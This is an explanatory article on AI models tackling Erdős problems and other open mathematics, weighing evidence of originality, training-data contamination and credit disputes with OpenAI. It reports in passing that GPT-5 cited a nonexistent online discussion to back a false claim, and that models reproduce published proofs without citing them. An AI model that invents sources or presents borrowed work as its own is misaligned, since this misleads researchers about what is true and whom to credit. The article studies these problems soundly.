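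Bloom, Tao and others soon began to post failed searches on the website too, listing the problems for which GPT-5 and other models had found no solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. These reports are useful because anyone can add one with little effort, but their strength as evidence depends on how often the search finds a solution when one exists, which nobody had measured.

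In another case from the same collection, the model gave a proof but left out the source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. A binary linear code is a set of strings of zeros and ones that satisfy parity checks, each requiring the digits in chosen positions to add up to an even number. In their problem, the positions stand for the possible edges between n points, and the code must contain no string that marks a clique, a group of points all joined to one another. They wanted to know the smallest number of checks needed.

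Choosing the checks at random shows that about n are enough. GPT-5 at first claimed that about n were also necessary, citing a nonexistent discussion on a question-and-answer site. After Guruswami and Gopalan challenged a later argument, it gave a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. They found a construction that achieves this number, which made the answer exact. Then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound as GPT-5's.

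When asked whether it knew anything about the question, a fresh session of GPT-5 Pro gave the right answer and cited Alon's paper. This doesn't establish that the first session had recalled the paper. The second may have found it on the web, and the first had made several false starts, as people do when working something out. But a model that half remembers a proof could make false starts too, so they are poor evidence of originality. Asking a new session what it knows about a problem is a sensible check before claiming a result. The researchers already knew of Alon's paper when they ran this query, however, so its success is weak evidence of how often the check would work.

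### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. A component that checks arguments written in ordinary mathematical language marked 212 of the answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the subject, narrowed these to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

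The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers. It judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Fifty of the correct ones answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 were 6.5% of the answers with a clear verdict and just under 2% of the problems attempted.

The team sorted the 13 into four classes. It published the paper in January 2026 and revised it on 5 February.

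| Class | What Aletheia did | January | 5 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known solution | 2 | 2 |
| Partial solution | Gave the first known answer to one part of a problem | 3 | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | Gave a solution that people later found in earlier work | 3 | 4 |
| Literature identification | Pointed to a published solution | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5 had done literature identification in October. The answer to problem 333 follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. Aletheia went through that paper's argument and cited the paper only in the last line. Without that citation, a reader could easily have mistaken the answer for a new proof.

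On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and Liam Price, a friend with no advanced training in mathematics, had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem on its own before any human did. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another user pointed to the 1977 paper within hours. Barreto acknowledged the mistake and asked members of the site to search the literature more carefully.

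The two versions of the Aletheia paper differ only on problem 935. The powerful part of a number is the part built from primes that divide it more than once, so the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. One of the problem's three questions is whether the powerful part of the product of three or more consecutive numbers, starting at n, can be larger than n² by any chosen factor. Aletheia showed that it can, using the equation x² − 8y² = 1, which has infinitely many whole-number solutions. It set n = 8y², so that n + 1 = x². Every prime that divides either of these numbers divides it more than once, so together they contribute n(n + 1) to the powerful part. For suitable solutions, n + 2 is also divisible by the square of a large prime, which supplies the extra factor.

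After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that problem 367 contains almost the same question. Van Doorn had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, twelve days before Aletheia's run began. Feng and colleagues found from the agent's logs that it had not opened the page, and noted that the comment was posted after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff. They then reclassified the result from "partial solution" to "independent rediscovery".

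The team learned from a comment on the website that supplied the problems that somebody else had already found the solution. The proof and the evidence about how Aletheia found it were unchanged. If a team of mathematicians with a capable research agent can miss an earlier solution, a failed search is weak evidence that a result is new. Feng and colleagues call their classification at best "an upper bound on novelty". They found it harder to establish whether a solution already existed than to check that it was right. Their count of new results fell from a high of nine to five by the January version and four by February, and every drop came from sorting out the literature rather than from errors in the mathematics.

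### What "independent" would require

The label "independent rediscovery" rests on the agent's logs, which can show what it looked up during the task but not what it had learned in training. To show that a rediscovery was strictly independent, someone would have to check that neither the earlier solution nor a close variant appeared in the pretraining text, the data from any later stage of training (including text written by other models), the search results the agent saw or the prompt. The check would have to cover the exact version of the model that produced the proof.

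The four cases differ widely by this standard. Problem 935 is the best supported, because the date of van Doorn's comment makes it very unlikely that the model had trained on it. A knowledge cutoff may not account for fine-tuning data, but twelve days is very little time to fine-tune a model on a new comment and then use it. The model could still have learned all the argument's ingredients from other sources, since Feng and colleagues say the argument is well known to experts and at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

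Problem 659 asks for a set of points with few distinct distances overall, in which any four points still determine at least three. A 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer contains essentially the same result as Aletheia's proof, but it omits one arrangement of four points that a full proof has to exclude and that Aletheia's does exclude. According to the logs, the agent did not open the post, but the post had been online for eleven years and could well have been in the pretraining data.

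The proof of Problem 397 is even weaker evidence that the model could have found a solution unaided. It is essentially the solution to the 2012 Chinese olympiad selection question, which was on a public forum where one user called it "too easy". We would expect a model's training data to include olympiad questions with short solutions.

The logs raise suspicion about problem 1089, which asks how many points in d-dimensional space guarantee at least n different distances between them. For fixed n and large d, the number grows like d^(n−1)/(n−1)!. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had settled this in a remark in their 1981 paper. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the 1983 sequel, which has nearly the same title and authors, and took half of its proof from that sequel. Feng and colleagues keep the label because the case meets their definition, but they consider it "a very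 likely case" of what they call subconscious plagiarism.

Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" to mean that a model reproduces something it learned in training without crediting the source. The word "subconscious" suggests a human mental process, but the charge requires only that the training data contained the argument and that the model's output depended on it. When another internal model proved a stronger version of problem 75 by essentially the argument of a 1982 paper, Feng and colleagues had difficulty telling from its logs whether it had rediscovered the proof or copied it. Partly for this reason, they argue that people should always be the authors of mathematics papers, since only people can take responsibility for the attributions.

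Google could at least search its training data for the Bannais' remark and Sheffer's post, although the search might miss reworded copies.

### Tao's list and the totals

Tao started a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, it credited AI tools with helping to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature. That same month, Feng and colleagues counted only eight complete and two partial solutions that they considered novel and that language models had found autonomously, including their own four.

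One problem on Feng and colleagues' list, 281, already had a solution in the literature. Before that solution turned up, Tao had called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder. Feng and colleagues kept the problem on their list because Tao considered the model's proof "rather different" from the earlier one, so the argument may well have been new even though the theorem was old. The result for problem 728 seems to be new, but Tao noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

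The totals on Bloom's site also include human work. In January 2026 the site listed 483 of 1,179 problems as solved. By August, Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open. A problem's status can also change because somebody found an old proof, as happened with some of the 111 problems that moved to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, before the rush of AI attempts.

The Decoder summarises Tao's warnings about the list. The problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and mathematicians never seriously studied many of the easier ones, so a problem that stayed open for 50 years may have had no one working on it for most of that time. Failures also tend to go unreported. In a separate database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which records attempts as well as successes, the success rate of AI tools was one to two per cent, with most successes on the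 easier problems.

### Problem 1196

Neglect makes it harder to judge originality, because there may be no expert who would recognise an old solution. Problem 1196 was different in this respect. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each primitive set A a score:

f(A) = sum of 1/(a log a) over all a in A

Erdős showed that the score cannot exceed a fixed maximum, and conjectured that the set of all primes has the highest score. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this conjecture in 2022. Problem 1196 asks about sets that contain only large numbers. Erdős conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman had also tried to prove this, but got stuck.

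In April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the prompt contained only the problem statement. Price did not know the problem's history and so could not have hinted at the method. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Barreto noticed the answer was unusual and alerted experts. Lichtman considered the model's write-up poor, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao later shortened the proof, and in May they published a paper on the result with Price, Barreto and others.

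The experts judged the argument new because they knew what people had tried before. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, and so "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". GPT-5.4 Pro started with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Tao and Lichtman also saw possible uses for the method elsewhere, which would be surprising if specialists had long used it.

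This is much stronger evidence than a failed search by someone outside the field. Lichtman was one of the people most likely to have known of a published proof, so the chance that the training data contained a complete one is small. The evidence that it didn't contain the idea of using the formula is weaker, because a remark in a distant paper could have suggested the connection, and specialists in primitive sets might never have read it. Tao thought the problem had perhaps been easier than people expected, and said "the jury is still out" on the method's long-term importance.

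### A benchmark made of open problems

Problem 1196 is still one success among an unknown number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite four defects that Tao finds in this kind of evidence: unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help and possible contamination. They add a fifth, that different models seldom attempt the same problems, so we can't tell from the successes which model is better or when the ability first appeared.

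FrontierMath Erdős, published by the research group Epoch AI, is designed to deal with all five. (Epoch's original FrontierMath uses problems with known answers.) It reports the result for every conjecture on a fixed list of 68, so readers can calculate each model's success rate. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help and uses the same published software as every other model.

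Contamination is the one defect that a fixed procedure can't remove, so Adamczewski and Bloom address it by choosing problems with no known published solution for a model to repeat. The October 2025 episode showed that a problem labelled "open" may already have a published solution. From the 652 problems still open, however, Bloom chose those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians have studied most of them intensively for decades, so a forgotten solution is far less likely than for an obscure problem.

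The models also have no internet access during the test, so they can't find a solution that someone posts while it is running. They can search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022, which gives them many known ideas to draw on. The benchmark therefore can't show that the ideas in a proof are the model's own, and Adamczewski and Bloom do not claim that it does.

Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any of the 68 conjectures. It resolved 2, or 3%. The other four were two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra proved the conjecture in problem 126 and disproved the one in problem 74, which says that a graph can need infinitely many colours even though every finite piece of it is extremely close to bipartite. At that success rate, each resolution costs about $10,000.

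Further attempts with Astra, under looser limits and with varied settings, brought the total to five conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, aged 18. It concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of members has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude these extra results from the benchmark score because the number of attempts varied between problems.

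The repeated attempts also give some indirect evidence about whether Astra was recalling its arguments. It disproved the conjecture in problem 74 six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think these disproofs contain three distinct arguments. They also count three distinct arguments among its four proofs for problem 126. A model recalling one text would be more likely to give the same argument each time. Astra's two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same, which could mean that they had a common source or that one argument is much easier to find than the others.

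Even though the 68 conjectures were open, OpenAI could have trained Astra on an unpublished proof of one of them found by an earlier checkpoint. The company had announced on 1 August that Astra, then unreleased, had solved three other Erdős problems, so it was already running the model on problems of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom report no sign of such training, but their procedure would not detect it. In that case the proof would still have come from an OpenAI model and not from a human mathematician, but Astra's success would show less about how it would do on a problem it had not been trained on.

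## OpenAI's ten mathematical results: new theorems and uncredited ideas

The three Erdős problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 were part of a larger release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten results from an internal version of Astra, each of which settles or advances an open problem. They include a new limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space and the first known example of a group that is not "sofic". Astra wrote a Lean proof of every result, so the theorems are correct. Within days, though, mathematicians complained that the ball-packing and non-sofic group results drew on other people's recent ideas without proper credit.

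OpenAI says the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per solution. Each of Astra's resolutions on FrontierMath Erdős cost about fifty times as much, but that figure includes failed attempts. OpenAI did not say how many other problems Astra had tried. People then worked with the model to write up the solutions in OpenAI's nearly 250-page paper, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. Readers can't tell which of the paper's citations came from Astra.

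### Packing balls in high dimensions

The sphere-packing problem asks what share of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In most dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians prove upper limits instead. Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some Properties of Optimal Functions for Sphere Packing*, explain a method due to Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies that reduces the task to finding one good function. Call the function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves, f̂. The function must satisfy three conditions:

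- f(0) = f̂(0), and this value is positive
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at distance r or more from the origin
- f̂(t) ≥ 0 everywhere

Suppose the centres of the balls form a lattice Λ, a regular grid, with volume V per point and a shortest distance r between points. A standard identity, the Poisson summation formula, relates the sum of f over Λ to the sum of f̂ over a second lattice Λ*:

f(0) ≥ Σ f(x) over Λ = (1/V) · Σ f̂(t) over Λ* ≥ f̂(0)/V

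The left inequality holds because every term except f(0) is zero or negative, and the right one holds because f̂ is never negative. Since f(0) = f̂(0), V must be at least 1, so each ball of radius r/2 takes up at least one unit of volume. A similar argument covers irregular packings. The limit is stronger if such a function exists for a smaller r.

This method gave exact answers in dimensions 8 and 24, but nobody knew how good its limits could be in high dimensions. Astra proved that the best limit the method can give in dimension d shrinks like 2^(−0.6044d). The previous record, from 1978, was 2^(−0.5991d). In 1,000 dimensions the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Cohn and four colleagues had conjectured this exact rate in 2020, so Astra's training data very probably contained the right answer, though not a proof of it.

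Astra's proof relies on the Mellin transform, which integrates a function against powers of the distance from the origin. For functions that depend only on that distance, it turns the Fourier transform into a reflection of one variable and multiplication by a known factor. The proof rescales f and subtracts it from its own Fourier transform. The positive and negative parts of the difference cancel exactly, and the negative part lies inside a ball whose radius depends on how good f is. The Mellin transform shows that the negative part cannot fit in a ball of radius much below √d/π, which limits how good f can be. Astra modified the Mellin transform of a bell curve to reach that limit.

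Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, but the article does not identify the argument. The 2016 paper is probably the one with Cohn, and its most visible overlap with the proof is the Mellin transform. Cohn and Miller computed the transform's values for the best functions in dimensions 8 and 24 and found unexplained patterns in them.

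The introduction to OpenAI's chapter credits Cohn, Elkies and Dmitry Gorbachev with the method and the 2020 group with the conjecture, but does not mention the 2016 paper. The chapter cites a 1971 textbook and an online handbook for the Mellin identity. If Miller means this step, the dispute is over whether the idea of applying a textbook identity to this problem needed credit. It may well have, since choosing the right tool is often the hard part of a proof. The theorem is new, because the rate was still a conjecture in 2020.

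### A group that is not sofic

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The idea of a sofic group goes back to work by Mikhail Gromov in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. More exactly, for any finite part and any tolerance ε > 0, there must be a finite set Y, and a permutation σ(g) of Y for each element g, such that

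d(σ(gh), σ(g)σ(h)) < ε, and d(σ(g), 1) > 1 − ε unless g = 1

Here d is the share of points in Y that two permutations send to different places, and 1 is the operation that changes nothing. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example of a sofic group. For a large N, σ(m) can move each of N points in a circle m places along. For more than 25 years nobody found a group that was not sofic.

Astra's proof builds on two published theorems about expanders, which are networks with no large part that is nearly cut off from the rest. A few chosen permutations define a network by linking each point of Y to the points where they send it. In 2016 Gábor Kun, of the Rényi Institute in Budapest, proved that the networks of groups with a rigidity condition called property (T) split into expanders after changes to a negligible share of the links.

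In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of TU Dresden, considered a group with two subgroups, K and J, in which every element of K commutes with every element of J. They proved that if K's network is a single expander, then any finite part of J's multiplication table must occur exactly in some finite group. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which a model wrote from the original chains of thought, sketches the reason. If two permutations almost commute with K, the points on which they agree have few links to the other points. In an expander, the two permutations must therefore agree almost everywhere or almost nowhere. Grouping the nearly identical permutations then gives an exact finite table.

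These theorems suggest a way to build a group that is not sofic. Thompson's group V, a well-known infinite group, has finite parts that occur in no finite group. If J is V, K has property (T), and K's network is a single expander, a sofic approximation would contradict the 2019 theorem. But Kun's 2016 theorem gives many expanders, and J's permutations may carry points from one to another. For example, if the network consists of two identical expanders, swapping them commutes with K but moves every point to the other expander.

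Astra found a group in which this escape is impossible. Its elements are 9-by-9 matrices with entries from the binary Leavitt algebra, a number system with the same structure as the 2-by-2 matrices over itself. Because of this self-similarity, one subgroup with property (T) contains a smaller copy of itself, K, with room beside it for a copy of V. Two elements of the larger group each shrink the subgroup onto K. The proof compares the expanders before and after shrinking, matches them up, and extracts one that works for both K and V. The 2019 theorem then gives the contradiction.

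The Rényi Institute (2026) describes the matching method as new and says that OpenAI names both earlier theorems as its paper's principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the result but found it less novel on closer reading. Scientific American reports that Thom called it "creative and at the same time elementary" on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow.

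Probably nobody had joined the two theorems before. Kun is an author of both and would very likely have known if somebody had. Specialists also used the result immediately. The reference site MathWorld lists papers from August 2026 on further non-sofic groups, one by Kun and Thom and one by Fournier-Facio.

But Thom had been working on the same gap. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months talking to ChatGPT about the matching of expanders. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he wrote to Sellke and Bubeck at OpenAI soon after the announcement to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the model could access them while it worked. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened.

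In September Thom called that answer dishonest. By then OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof and faced the same question from two other mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as telling them it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI had not given Thom that caveat. He had switched off training on his conversations only on 29 June, a month before the announcement.

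Thom was also surprised by the route Astra took. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes him as saying that his approach with Kun "was not the main line of attack", and that methods from quantum games looked more promising. His surprise is weak evidence that Astra learned the route from his conversations. *How the Ideas Came Together* lists several early shortcuts that failed, some of which seem to belong to the quantum-games approach, so Astra may have tried the popular route first. Both theorems were also in print, and a careful reader could notice the gap between them. Still, the account of the failed shortcuts comes from OpenAI and covers only Astra's reasoning, not its training. Thom does not claim to have proof, but he has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, which only the company can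 do.

### The charge of misconduct

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them". Miller called this deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas behind the soficity proof, and blamed the company's publicity.

The announcement originally said that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This is defensible if read narrowly, since nobody had found a non-sofic group or, since 1978, improved the general exponent for sphere packing. But most readers would take it to mean that mathematicians were stuck, when Kun and Thom had already proved the theorems that Astra's argument needed. OpenAI later changed the announcement to call the problems only "long-standing". A spokesperson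 said the company was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper.

There is little evidence that OpenAI deliberately hid its reliance on earlier work. Its paper credits Kun and Thom, and one missing citation to Cohn and Miller could be an oversight. The people who prepared the paper are still at fault, because they could have asked specialists before releasing it. In the announcement, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which Lean had already established, but the complaints were about credit, which no program had checked.

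How the paper presents its arguments makes credit harder to assign. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who studies quantum games, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the paper's chapter on that subject spends pages on routine setup and then introduces the crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Yuen also asks to hear from any experts who find the calculations familiar. When a paper presents routine, borrowed and new steps in the same tone, only someone who already knows the sources can tell them apart.

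Most mathematics combines known ideas, so some people think complaints like Miller's hold AI to an unfair standard. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) gave the example of Andrew Wiles, whose work on Fermat's Last Theorem drew on algebraic geometry, representation theory, complex analysis and more. This doesn't answer Miller's objection to the missing credit, because mathematicians who combine known ideas are supposed to say where they got them.

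### What a missing citation shows

The question of credit had already come up in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε > 0. The model showed that for some fixed ε > 0 the number can exceed n^(1+ε). vzocca reports in *A Discovery by Accident?* that the mathematician Will Sawin soon found an explicit exponent of about 1.014. The true exponent could be as high as 4/3.

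The construction treats points in the plane as complex numbers, so two points are 1 apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Suppose U is a large set of complex numbers with absolute value 1, and adding any member of U to every point in some finite set leaves that set almost unchanged. Then nearly every point in the finite set has about as many neighbours at distance 1 as U has members. The model looked for a large enough U using number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the fractions with roots of polynomials. It used a technique associated with Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. vzocca counts three existing bodies of work behind the proof, which nobody had combined in this way before.

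OpenAI published commentaries by mathematicians alongside the proof. In one, quoted on Slashdot, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard pointed out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. If a human author had left out those citations, Wood wrote, mathematicians would assume that the author did not know the earlier work, because their professional norms require them to cite whatever influenced them. They can't assume this about the model, because it is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

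Suppose a reader thinks an author is equally likely to have borrowed an idea or found it independently, and then sees no citation. An author who didn't know the earlier work would have nothing to cite. If human authors fail to cite 5% of the ideas they knowingly borrow, the missing citation lowers the chance of borrowing from 50% to about 5%. If a model fails to cite 80% of the ideas it borrows, the chance falls only to about 44%.

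So Wood is right that a missing citation is much weaker evidence of independence for a model than for a person, but this does not mean that the model borrowed the idea. Calling a model "familiar" with the literature is also imprecise, since it may not recall a paper it was trained on. In this example, the missing citation is still very slight evidence of independence, and the reader has to rely on other evidence, such as how similar the two arguments are.

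The presumption is not perfectly reliable for people either, since they can forget where they met an idea. The 80% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how often models omit their sources. Researchers could measure this by giving an open model problems whose solutions depend on papers known to be in its training data, and counting how often it fails to cite them. The soficity paper suggests that models don't always omit their sources, but people helped to write it and may have added the citations.

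Wood's argument also changes the purpose of citation. A human author can honestly list the papers that influenced a proof, but no one can do this reliably for a model. The people who publish a model's proof would therefore have to search for related work and cite it whether or not the model used it. OpenAI could have credited Miller on that basis without admitting that Astra had copied anything.

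### What a famous problem rules out

Another reader on Slashdot, who works in a closely related area of mathematics, argued that nobody can dismiss the 1946 result as a forgotten solution, because the problem is so well known that it comes up in undergraduate courses and people would have noticed a printed solution. For problem 1196, people could at least suggest that a proof was hidden in the training data.

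This is a strong argument against recall of a complete solution. It also weakens the objection that OpenAI may have tried hundreds of problems and reported only the successes. If a model that can't solve such problems had a 0.0001 chance of recalling a full solution to a famous one, it would have about a 7% chance of recalling at least one in 700 attempts. With the 0.005 chance used earlier for an ordinary open problem, it had a 97% chance.

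The argument is strongest when the answer contradicts what the field expected. Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture, so a published disproof would have been news, and later authors would have stopped treating the conjecture as probably true.

Two results from autumn 2026 are even clearer cases. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponents in the running times for these problems below 2 and 3, respectively, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.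 If a refutation had already been in print, it would have undermined a large body of work, so somebody would have noticed it.

In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent for multiplying large matrices is exactly 9/4. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The training data is very unlikely to have contained a proof that all of them had missed.

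None of this rules out that the proofs share ideas with earlier work. Ellenberg and Venkatesh's technique was in print before the model used it, and decisive steps in the proofs about 3SUM and matrices could also have been published earlier. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the Anthropic model's proof, so they were well placed to recognise a borrowed step, but only if they knew its source.

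The surprising answer may also have been easier to find than the problem's fame suggests. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the solution to the 1946 problem as straightforward in hindsight and says it used existing tools. Wood thinks that belief in the conjecture had held people back. She says the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. The result could therefore be entirely the model's own and still be little evidence of how the model would do on a famous problem where experts had searched in the right direction.

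A problem's fame also doesn't prevent leaks from unpublished work. It may make them more likely, because when more mathematicians work on a problem, more of them are likely to discuss half-finished ideas with a chatbot, as Thom did. A search of the published literature would not find those conversations.

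## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the mathematicians who had used its tools

Thom had asked OpenAI whether his ChatGPT conversations had helped its model. In September 2026 two other mathematicians raised the same question about a more famous result. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had published closely related results. The two had worked privately on these results for about a year with several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Axios framed the dispute as being about whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries.

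Other people's work could have helped OpenAI's agents in four ways. OpenAI may have trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, or its staff or agents may have opened those sessions directly. The agents may also have read published papers that both teams built on, and these almost certainly helped. Finally, OpenAI had heard a rumour that somebody had already solved the problem, and it confirms that it acted on this. Only OpenAI has the records that would show whether it used the sessions.

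### The problem and the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any external force. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

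Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, which lists four statements. A proof of any one of them would settle it. Statements A and B say that a flow with no external force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down even though it starts smooth and the force on it is smooth. (A and C are about infinite space, and B and D are about a flow that repeats periodically.)

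OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of statements C and D, which Lean has verified. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out. The fluid's speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite.

This is hard even when a force is allowed. One can invent a flow, put it into the equation and solve for f, but if the flow's speed becomes infinite, f usually will too. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction have to grow without limit and still cancel precisely enough to leave f smooth.

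Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singularities using a force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth functions can add up to a rough one. For example, every term of cos x + cos(4x)/2 + cos(16x)/4 + … is smooth, but the sum has no slope at any point. The remaining step was to build a cascade whose total force was smooth.

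Buckmaster and Alpöge took that step for the Euler equations and two related systems. They also believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking it. OpenAI's agents took the step for Navier–Stokes itself.

### Two accounts of the same weeks

Buckmaster published a statement with the pair's results, and OpenAI described its own work in its announcement.

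| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The pair obtain a singularity with a smooth force for the Euler equations | |
| 22 August | Lean verifies the proof | |
| 28 August | | OpenAI is training a new internal model from this date |
| 1 September | | Staff hear that two Millennium problems have been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones |
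| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour and gets a reply the same day | |
| 5 September | | The agents complete the proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI staff tell Buckmaster about the proof in two calls | Lean verification is complete, and OpenAI contacts the pair |
| 7 September | The pair publish their results | |
| 8 September | | OpenAI publishes its proof |

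The two sides' dates are compatible, and both agree that OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing of the pair's progress, but their accounts differ on how much people contributed. Buckmaster says OpenAI's staff first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. He says he then learned during the calls that a team had worked on the problem, tried several things and used Codex to write the prompt he was shown. An early report in Scientific American still described OpenAI as completing the proof with a single prompt.

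OpenAI's published description is much closer to what Buckmaster learned by the end of the calls. Its staff gave the different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems, to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations with no external force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

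Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. On 13 October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) described the two mathematicians as accusing OpenAI of ripping off their unpublished work. Their position may have hardened by then, or the magazine may have simplified it. Tom Howarth reported on the case in Science a week later, and according to Research POP's summary of his article, *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), Buckmaster did not claim to have proof.

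### Papers that both teams could read

Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI's staff told him their proof used a force. He knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the Millennium problem that way, and he did not think a model given only the problem statement would choose that approach within days.

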